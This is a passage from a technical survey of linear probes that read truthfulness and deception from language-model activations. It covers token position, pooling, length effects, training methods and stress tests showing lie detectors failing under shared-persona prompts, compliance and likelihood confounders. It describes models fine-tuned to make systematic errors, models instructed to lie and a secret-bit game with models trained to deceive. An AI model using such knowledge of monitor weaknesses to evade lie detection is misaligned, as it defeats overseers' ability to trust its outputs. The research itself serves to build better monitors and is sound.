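*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) raised the question of token position earlier, in research on models' own answers. The researchers let four models answer questions freely and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct. They defined the exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would alter whether the answer is correct, regardless of the text that follows. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the exact answer is "Hartford". They used another language model to locate these tokens.

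The table gives the AUROC of probes at three positions for two of the models. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and Winobias tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns.

| Token read | Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | Mistral-7B, Winobias | Mistral-7B, Math | Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B, Winobias | Llama-3-8B, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
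| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The exact answer token scored best in every column, beating the last token of the response by between 0.02 and 0.18. The token right after the exact answer did about as well. In a short statement such as "The city of Paris is in France.", that token is the full stop, so these results give no reason to avoid reading the full stop there. They suggest that a probe should not read the end of a long response if the claim came much earlier.

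Orgad and colleagues chose the layer separately for each token position and appear to have fitted a separate probe for each position. The table therefore shows where the information is easiest to read, but not whether one frozen direction would work at all three positions.

The token in the first row comes at the end of the question, before the model has answered. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the activation there indicates whether the model can generally answer the question. An easy question usually gets a correct answer, so a probe can predict correctness from difficulty alone. Using matched true and false statements removes this cue.

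Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, separated probe predictions that depend on the question from those that depend on the answer alone. Across 12 models and four sets of questions, they blocked the flow of information from the question's key words, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", to later tokens. If the probe's prediction flipped, they called the case question-anchored, and otherwise answer-anchored. Blocking random words from the question had almost no effect.

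Two further experiments supported the division. Replacing the question's key words with those from another question flipped question-anchored predictions far more often than answer-anchored ones. When Luo and colleagues ran the model on the answer alone, the answer-anchored predictions barely changed. Question-anchored cases involved better-known entities, and the models answered more of them correctly. For rarer facts, the probes relied more on the answer's own text.

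This matters for a truth probe because "It is Columbia" can't be correct or incorrect without a question. A prediction that stays the same when the question is removed may come from a cue such as a hesitant tone, or from the rest of the answer. The paper's example answer goes on to mention the South Carolina State House, from which a model could infer the question. Some of the division may also reflect confidence, because a prediction near the threshold flips more easily than one far from it.

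For statements, a dataset with balanced country names already includes the equivalent check, because it pairs the same ending with different cities.

### One token or many

A probe can also use pooling, which combines all the tokens instead of choosing one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several pooling formulas. Here θ is the direction, a₁ to a_S are the activations at a text's S tokens, and T is the size of a window that slides along the text.

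| Reading | Score of the text |
|---|---|
| Last token | θ·a_S |
| Mean | (1/S) · Σ θ·a_s |
| Maximum | the largest θ·a_s |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest average of θ·a_s over T neighbouring tokens |

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues for pooling activations across tokens because each activation compresses and filters the text before it, so several together can contain a signal that no single one retains. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested pooling on truthfulness and on the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews. For truthfulness, they joined each TruthfulQA question to one of its true or false answers and pooled only the answer's tokens. The table shows the AUROC for the last token and how much pooling changed it. An asterisk marks differences that remained significant after correction for multiple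 comparisons.

| Concept | Model | Last token | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.051* | −0.016* |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.092* | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.101* | −0.013* |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | −0.043* | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | −0.078* | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | −0.054* | +0.009 |

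The last token was significantly better in 8 of the 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. Five of the eight concern truthfulness.

Taking the maximum caused large losses because Sadeghi and Becker fitted the direction on last tokens and then applied it to every token of the answer, including those before the claim was complete. They point out that a direction fitted on all tokens might do better, but they didn't test one. The comparison with the mean is fairer because they fitted a new direction on averaged activations. The last token's advantage there was small, at most 0.016. Reading the last token is therefore a sound default for short answers.

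Pooling also makes a score depend on length. The maximum tends to rise with length because a longer text is more likely to contain a token that scores high by chance. If token scores were independent and standard normal, the expected maximum would rise from 1.16 for 5 tokens to 1.87 for 20, with no change in truth. In an average, extra tokens dilute the ones that reflect whether the statement is true. Only "France" and the full stop come late enough to do so in the 8-token Paris sentence, where they make up a quarter of the average. After a neutral lead-in of 24 tokens, they make up a sixteenth, and the gap between true and false scores shrinks accordingly.

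### A test that changes only the length

A length test adds words irrelevant to the claim and keeps everything else the same. Commands make good filler because they are neither true nor false. A factual sentence such as "Lists can be long" has a truth value of its own, which the probe might detect instead of the claim's. Commands to judge whether the claim is true are unsuitable because they change the model's task.

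| Version | Text | Token read |
|---|---|---|
| Short | The city of Paris is in France. | Full stop after "France" |
| Words before | Take the next sentence from the list. The city of Paris is in France. | Full stop after "France" |
| Words after | The city of Paris is in France. Then turn to the next page. | Full stop after "page" |

The token is a full stop in all three versions. In the version with words after the claim, the tester should also read the full stop after "France". Later text can't affect that token, so its score must match the short version's apart from rounding errors.

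Longer versions can have 10, 40 and 160 tokens of filler. When the filler follows the claim, it is best to keep the last sentence fixed and add the other filler sentences before it, so that the words just before the reading position never change. The tester also needs several different fillers of each length. If two 40-token fillers give results as far apart as 10-token and 160-token fillers do, the differences probably come from the fillers' content rather than their length.

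The tester fits the direction on the short version, then compares the frozen and refitted AUROC at each length, as for any other change of form. If both fall to 0.5 at the last full stop as the text after the claim grows, the model has not carried the information forward to that token in a form that a linear probe can read. The information is still present at the full stop after "France", so a monitor would have to read the end of each claim.

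True and false statements must have the same distribution of lengths in the training data and in the main test. Balancing country names across true and false statements removes length differences such as that between "France" and "the United Arab Emirates". The tester can then break the balance to see whether length shifts the score. In the following example, true statements score 1 on average and false ones −1, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The filler lowers every score by 1.

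| Statements with filler | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.92 |
| All | 0.92 |
| A random half | 0.90 |
| Only the true ones | 0.76 |
| Only the false ones | 0.98 |

The shift is invisible when every statement is lengthened, and almost invisible when the lengths are mixed at random. It is clear in the last two rows, which also show how a dataset with longer false statements could make a mediocre direction look excellent.

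### The evidence on length

A brief search of the literature found no study that applies a frozen truth direction while changing only the statement's length. The closest experiments also change something else.

Some datasets contain longer statements that combine simpler ones. Bao and colleagues join two claims on the same topic with "and" or "or". The counting tasks in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* use statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A model has to evaluate several facts and combine the results to judge either kind of statement, so a lower AUROC could come from the extra reasoning rather than the added length.

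The examples in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* suggest that the reasoning a statement requires matters more than its length. The paper's sample conjunction of two city facts has 21 words, while the counting statement above has 14. Yet probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separate true from false conjunctions almost perfectly in early to middle layers, and reach that accuracy only in late layers when the statement counts over five cities. When it counts over two cities, early to middle layers are again enough. According to the paper, this is because "exactly 2" of two cities means both, so the model can check the two facts without counting.

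Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, added text to otherwise unchanged statements. They instructed four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute each statement, with and without a passage of context. The passages averaged 51 to 658 words, depending on the dataset. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true response, then measured the angle between the vector obtained with the passage and the one obtained without it. The two vectors were roughly at right angles in early layers and became more similar in middle layers, but never coincided.

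Adarsh and colleagues then replaced the relevant passages with irrelevant text of the same word count, including random characters, random words and unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs. On a set of science fact-checks, relevant passages turned Llama-3.1-8B's vectors by only 3 to 7 degrees more than irrelevant text did. In the two smallest models, irrelevant text often turned the vectors more than relevant passages did. This is consistent with added text turning the vectors whatever its content, but they didn't vary the amount of text for a given statement.

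We also learn little about truth from their angle, because it measures how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, whichever of the two is correct. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both of its vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged. They also computed new vectors for every kind of context, so the results don't show whether a direction from the short version would still separate true from false.

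Probes for other properties show that length can matter in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a test error of 2.38 percent for a probe trained on long inputs, some up to a million tokens long. Training on these inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A probe with a different pooling design, trained only on short inputs, had an error of 2.53 percent. A probe trained on short texts can therefore still work on long ones, at least when its design allows for length. Nobody seems to have established whether the same is true of a truth direction read at a single token.

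## Training a direction that depends less on form

Most of the experiments so far fit a direction first and then look for its weaknesses. A tester who knows those weaknesses can try to train a better direction by changing either the training objective or the data. Changing the data takes more work but has produced better results so far.

### Rewarding agreement between paraphrases

The most direct approach makes agreement between paraphrases part of the training objective. In 2023, a team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked on such a method, called VINC (variance, invariance and negative covariance), as a follow-up to contrast-consistent search. VINC needs truth labels only to settle which end of the direction means "true", although an optional fourth term in the objective can also use them.

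The data consist of facts, each written as several paraphrases of a statement and several paraphrases of its negation. Training looks for the vector w of length 1 that maximises

wᵀAw, with A = α·A_var + β·A_inv + γ·A_neg

where the tester chooses the weights α, β and γ. Each matrix measures one property of the scores:

- **Variance.** Average the scores of each statement's paraphrases and take the variance of these averages across facts. Do the same for the negations and add the two.
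- **Invariance.** Take the variance of the scores among the paraphrases of one statement, average it over all facts, add the same quantity for the negations, and put a minus sign in front. The result is zero if all paraphrases of a statement have the same score.
- **Negative covariance.** Take the covariance between a statement's average score and its negation's, and multiply it by −2. The result is positive if one tends to be high when the other is low.

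The invariance term would be useless alone, because a direction along which nothing varies gives all paraphrases the same score. The variance term rules out such directions.

Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated numbers. The first is +2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, in every wording. The second measures how formal the wording is. Its average differs between facts with a variance of 5, its values differ between paraphrases of one fact with a variance of 3, and its average is the same for a statement and its negation. If half the statements are true, the terms are:

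| Direction | Variance | Invariance | Negative covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Formality | 10 | −6 | −10 |

With the variance term alone, formality scores 10 and truth scores 8. Adding the invariance term with equal weight lowers formality to 4 and leaves truth at 8. Adding the third term raises truth to 16 and lowers formality to −6. The third term also penalises the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, which gives a statement and its negation the same reading. But no term penalises a feature such as "commonly believed", which stays the same across paraphrases and reverses under negation.

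Finding the best w requires no iterative training. The best w is an eigenvector of A, a vector that A only rescales, so that Aw = λw. When w has length 1, wᵀAw equals λ, so the best w is the eigenvector with the largest λ. The result therefore doesn't depend on random starting values, unlike that of contrast-consistent search.

EleutherAI tested the method on 12 tasks, each with a model fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains Bob. It trained the probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder ones with Bob. Averaged over all layers, the best settings had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for difference of means and 0.611 for a direction with equal weights on variance and negative covariance. All settings that used the variance term and left out negative covariance tied for best, so the invariance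 term apparently made little difference. EleutherAI judged that it "might be slightly useful", that the negative-covariance term was harmful when averaged over layers, and that the empirical side of the project was largely unsuccessful.

However, this experiment provides little evidence about rewording. Going from Alice to Bob changes the context and the difficulty of the questions. EleutherAI also averaged each probe's scores over all paraphrases before computing the AUROC, which hides any disagreement between paraphrases. To test whether the invariance term makes the probe less sensitive to wording, one could switch to a wording left out of training and measure how much the change in score varies from fact to fact.

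Rescaling the activations before fitting is simpler still, because it doesn't need paraphrases. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on large weights. If a cue varies five times as much as truth does, it needs only a fifth of the weight for the same effect, so relying on the cue incurs a smaller penalty. Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) simulated a cue that agreed with the label in 90 percent of the training examples but only half of the test examples. Whitening made the classifier nearly perfect when there were fewer noise features than training examples.

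Their evidence comes from simulations and standard benchmarks, not truth probes. Whitening also depends on the 10 percent of examples where cue and label disagree. If the two always agree and are equally noisy, the training data provides no basis for preferring one, and the whitened classifier gives them equal weight. Affirmative statements about cities have this problem because they are true exactly when the two names in them are associated.

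### Training on many kinds of data

More varied training data can supply the missing disagreements. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, from trivia questions to summarization. They trained linear probes on up to 41 of these datasets and tested them on eight others, whose tasks did not occur in training. The table shows the probes' accuracies for LLaMA-2-7B-chat. Guessing would give 50 percent.

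| Training data | Logistic regression (%) | Difference of means (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4 | 50.7 |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| The same, plus data from the test datasets | 79.1 | 71.6 |

The logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82.3 percent accurate on TruthfulQA itself, so its failure elsewhere was a failure to transfer. The last row shows roughly what a linear probe could achieve on the test datasets. With diverse training, the logistic probe achieved about two thirds of its possible improvement over guessing. In Mistral-7B, difference of means reached 77.1 percent accuracy on the unseen tasks.

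The number of tasks mattered more than the number of examples. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. A simple model shows why this is plausible. Suppose truth changes the activation by 1 along a direction shared by all datasets and by 2 along a direction specific to each dataset, with all directions at right angles. The difference of the means over m datasets then has a component of 1 along the shared direction and 2/m along each specific one. Its cosine with the shared direction is 1/√(1 + 4/m), which is 0.45 for one dataset, 0.85 for ten and 0.95 for 41. Adding examples from the same dataset only makes the estimate of its specific direction more precise.

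A cue that occurs in every dataset doesn't average out in this way. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo write convincing false answers for datasets that contained only correct ones, including TriviaQA, one of the test datasets. A probe that learned to recognise GPT-4's style could have used that cue across these datasets. The datasets also differ in content as well as form, so the gain can't be attributed only to less dependence on form.

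Ying and colleagues give the clearest example of a direction that training on narrow data fails to find. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one of five basic types of truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, worked on the other four. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two new sets of lies. In one set, a user with impressive credentials states an answer to a science question, and the model gives up its own answer to agree. In the other, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as a lie. A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe.

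This result shows that one direction can separate the two classes in every domain, even though the narrow probes didn't find it. A failed transfer therefore doesn't prove that there is no shared direction. The joint direction may still be a combination of narrower ones, and an intervention in Llama-3.1-8B is consistent with this. Most domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while the general direction slightly reduced it.

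The labels are also a problem for anyone who wants a truth direction, because "Paris is in France" would count as honest in the basic sets but as a lie after the instruction to be dishonest. A direction that handles both must classify the same sentence differently when the prompt changes. That may suit a lie detector, but a template test requires the classification to stay the same. To train a truth direction, the tester should label each statement by its truth value and ignore the prompt.

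### Varying the style

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, varied the form more directly. Kumar trained probes to distinguish responses that Gemma 3 models gave under an honest system prompt from those they gave under a deceptive one. Kumar then had the models respond in eight styles. Four styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) were added to the training data, and the other four (Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic) were used for testing. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters.

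| Layer | Training data | Mean AUROC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | No added styles | 0.485 |
| 34 | No added styles | 0.921 |
| 34 | Four added styles | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery in the table came from reading another layer. This suggests that narrow training data was not the only cause of the collapse to 0.485, although Kumar concludes that it was. The added styles contributed 0.062, and 0.063 in the 4-billion-parameter model. They may also have helped indirectly, since Kumar chose the new layer during the style-varied training. The improvement was largest for sarcasm, from 0.793 to 0.932 in the larger model.

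The better probe may be more robust at detecting the instruction to lie rather than false answers. In 29 to 41 percent of the "deceptive" examples, the model apparently answered correctly despite being told to lie. Kumar's original probes separated these examples from honest ones as well as they separated successful lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 in both cases, so they evidently respond to the instruction whether or not the answer is false. Adding pirate and poetic styles to the training data doesn't change this, because the "deceptive" examples in every style still include the instruction to lie.

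### Making the confounder contradict truth

If a confounder always accompanies truth in the training data, the tester has to add examples in which the two disagree. Adding conversations with rivals did this in Jayabahu's secret-bit game. In four of the models trained to deceive through rewards, the cosine between the probe's old and new directions was between 0.53 and 0.59, so the retrained probe didn't succeed by simply reversing its direction.

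Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, applied the same idea to factual statements. They first tested eight existing linear probes on models playing characters with false beliefs. The 15 characters include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each model answered about 1,500 questions twice, once as the ordinary assistant and once as one of these characters. For example, the assistant says the 1969 Moon landing was real, and a conspiracy theorist character says the government faked it.

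If each answer stays with its own system prompt, a probe can predict the label from the prompt alone. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt, a test they call shared-persona prefill. In this test, the true answer breaks character and is usually the less likely of the two.

To find out what the probes respond to, they built three further sets in which a single confounder runs against truth:

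- **Likelihood.** The model takes part in a quiz where false answers earn points, and nearly all the earlier answers are false. When it has to say whether 11 is a prime number, "No" is more probable than "Yes".
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes 7 × 6 to be 13, but leaves open whether the reply should agree with her. One reply gives 42 and the other 13.
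- **Compliance.** The system prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]". Other examples demand parentheses, so the brackets themselves don't reveal the label.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers who developed the probes named most of them. The Did-You-Lie probe comes from *Did you lie?* (2026).

| Probe | Training contrast | Own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
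|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | True and false statements, with negations | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Zou RepE | Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | Characters who lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
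| Did-You-Lie | Replies to "Did you lie?" after a lie or an honest answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy DolusChat | Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| MacDiarmid CP | "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Goldowsky-Dill SD | "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

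Five of the eight probes look useful when each answer keeps its own prompt, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94, but two of these five fall below chance under the shared persona. All the probes except the last do badly on the compliance set, and the last ranks false answers above true ones on the characters' own prompts.

The compliance results don't perfectly isolate one confounder, because an answer in the wrong brackets is probably also unlikely. But likelihood can't be the whole explanation, because the Marks/Bürger Truth and Did-You-Lie probes pass the likelihood set almost perfectly and still fail on compliance. The likelihood set is also easier because its example questions come with a "factual assessment" that states the right answer, so a probe could pass by detecting whether the reply matches the text before it.

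The failure of the Marks/Bürger Truth probe is surprising because its training statements contain no instructions. Perhaps the model represents "something is wrong here" in much the same way for a false statement and a broken rule, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### Questions that demand the false answer

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe. They added statements about the symbols of chemical elements to the Marks/Bürger data on cities and Spanish words, and presented everything as replies in a chat. A third of the training examples are yes/no questions with a system prompt that requires the wrong answer. In one example, the system prompt is an instruction to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data contain both replies to this question, with "Yes" labelled true and "No" labelled false.

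On these questions, the model assigns the false reply more than 99 percent of the probability it divides between the two answers. A probe that tracked compliance or likelihood would therefore get every question wrong, so logistic regression has to find a direction that depends on something else.

The probe reads the marker that ends the assistant's turn, which is the same token after every reply. The next table shows what each change contributed in Llama 3.3 70B.

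| Version | Own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statements, read at their final token | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Bare statements, read at the end-of-turn token | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.923 | 0.465 | 0.164 |
| Statements as chat replies, end-of-turn token | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus questions that demand the false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

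By itself, moving to the end-of-turn token raised the AUROC on the characters' own prompts from 0.628 to 0.900, most of the way to the full probe's 0.980. The low score in the first row was therefore largely due to reading the wrong token, and doesn't show that the model lacks a usable truth direction in role-play. But the new token did little for compliance, a problem that disappeared only with the added questions. The element symbols weren't responsible, because a version without them performed almost identically.

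The perfect score on compliance is not very surprising, since the training data contrasted compliance with truth. The result on persona belief is more informative, because the added questions raised the AUROC from 0.791 to 1.000 even though no training example mentions a character's private belief.

The best evidence that the new direction depends less on the prompt is a comparison in the paper's appendix. Von Klinski and colleagues tested the same pairs of answers after the ordinary assistant's prompt and after the character's. The new probe scored 0.978 with the assistant's prompt and 0.976 with the character's, while the Did-You-Lie probe fell from 0.991 to 0.328. Because the answers were identical, only the context can explain the drop. A mismatch between answer and prompt can't explain it alone, because each condition contains one answer per pair that its prompt didn't produce.

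The new probe does worst on fictional characters in all three models. For a British wizard from Harry Potter, its AUROC under the shared persona was 0.892 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.693 in Gemma 3 27B. Its average AUROC over all 15 characters never fell below 0.900, but on Gemma 3 the DolusChat probe did better under the shared persona, with 0.934.

### A probe that passed the confounder tests

The Did-You-Lie probe's results on Gemma 4 31B are a reason for caution about all such tests. The probe scored 1.000 on likelihood and persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. It also scored 1.000 when each character's answers stayed with that character's own prompt, but its AUROC was 0.171 under the shared persona.

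Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of further confounders they haven't identified. One candidate is whether a reply is sincere for the character the model is playing, because the probe reads the model's answer to a follow-up question about whether the previous reply was a lie. If a conspiracy theorist says that the Moon landing was real, the reply is true but insincere for the character, and a model still in character might treat it as a lie. The model needn't do the same in Nora's case, because her prompt explicitly allows replies that contradict her belief.

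A tester who had run only the three confounder sets would have approved this probe. The new probe also passes the shared-persona test, but von Klinski and colleagues expect that other confounders could still make it fail.
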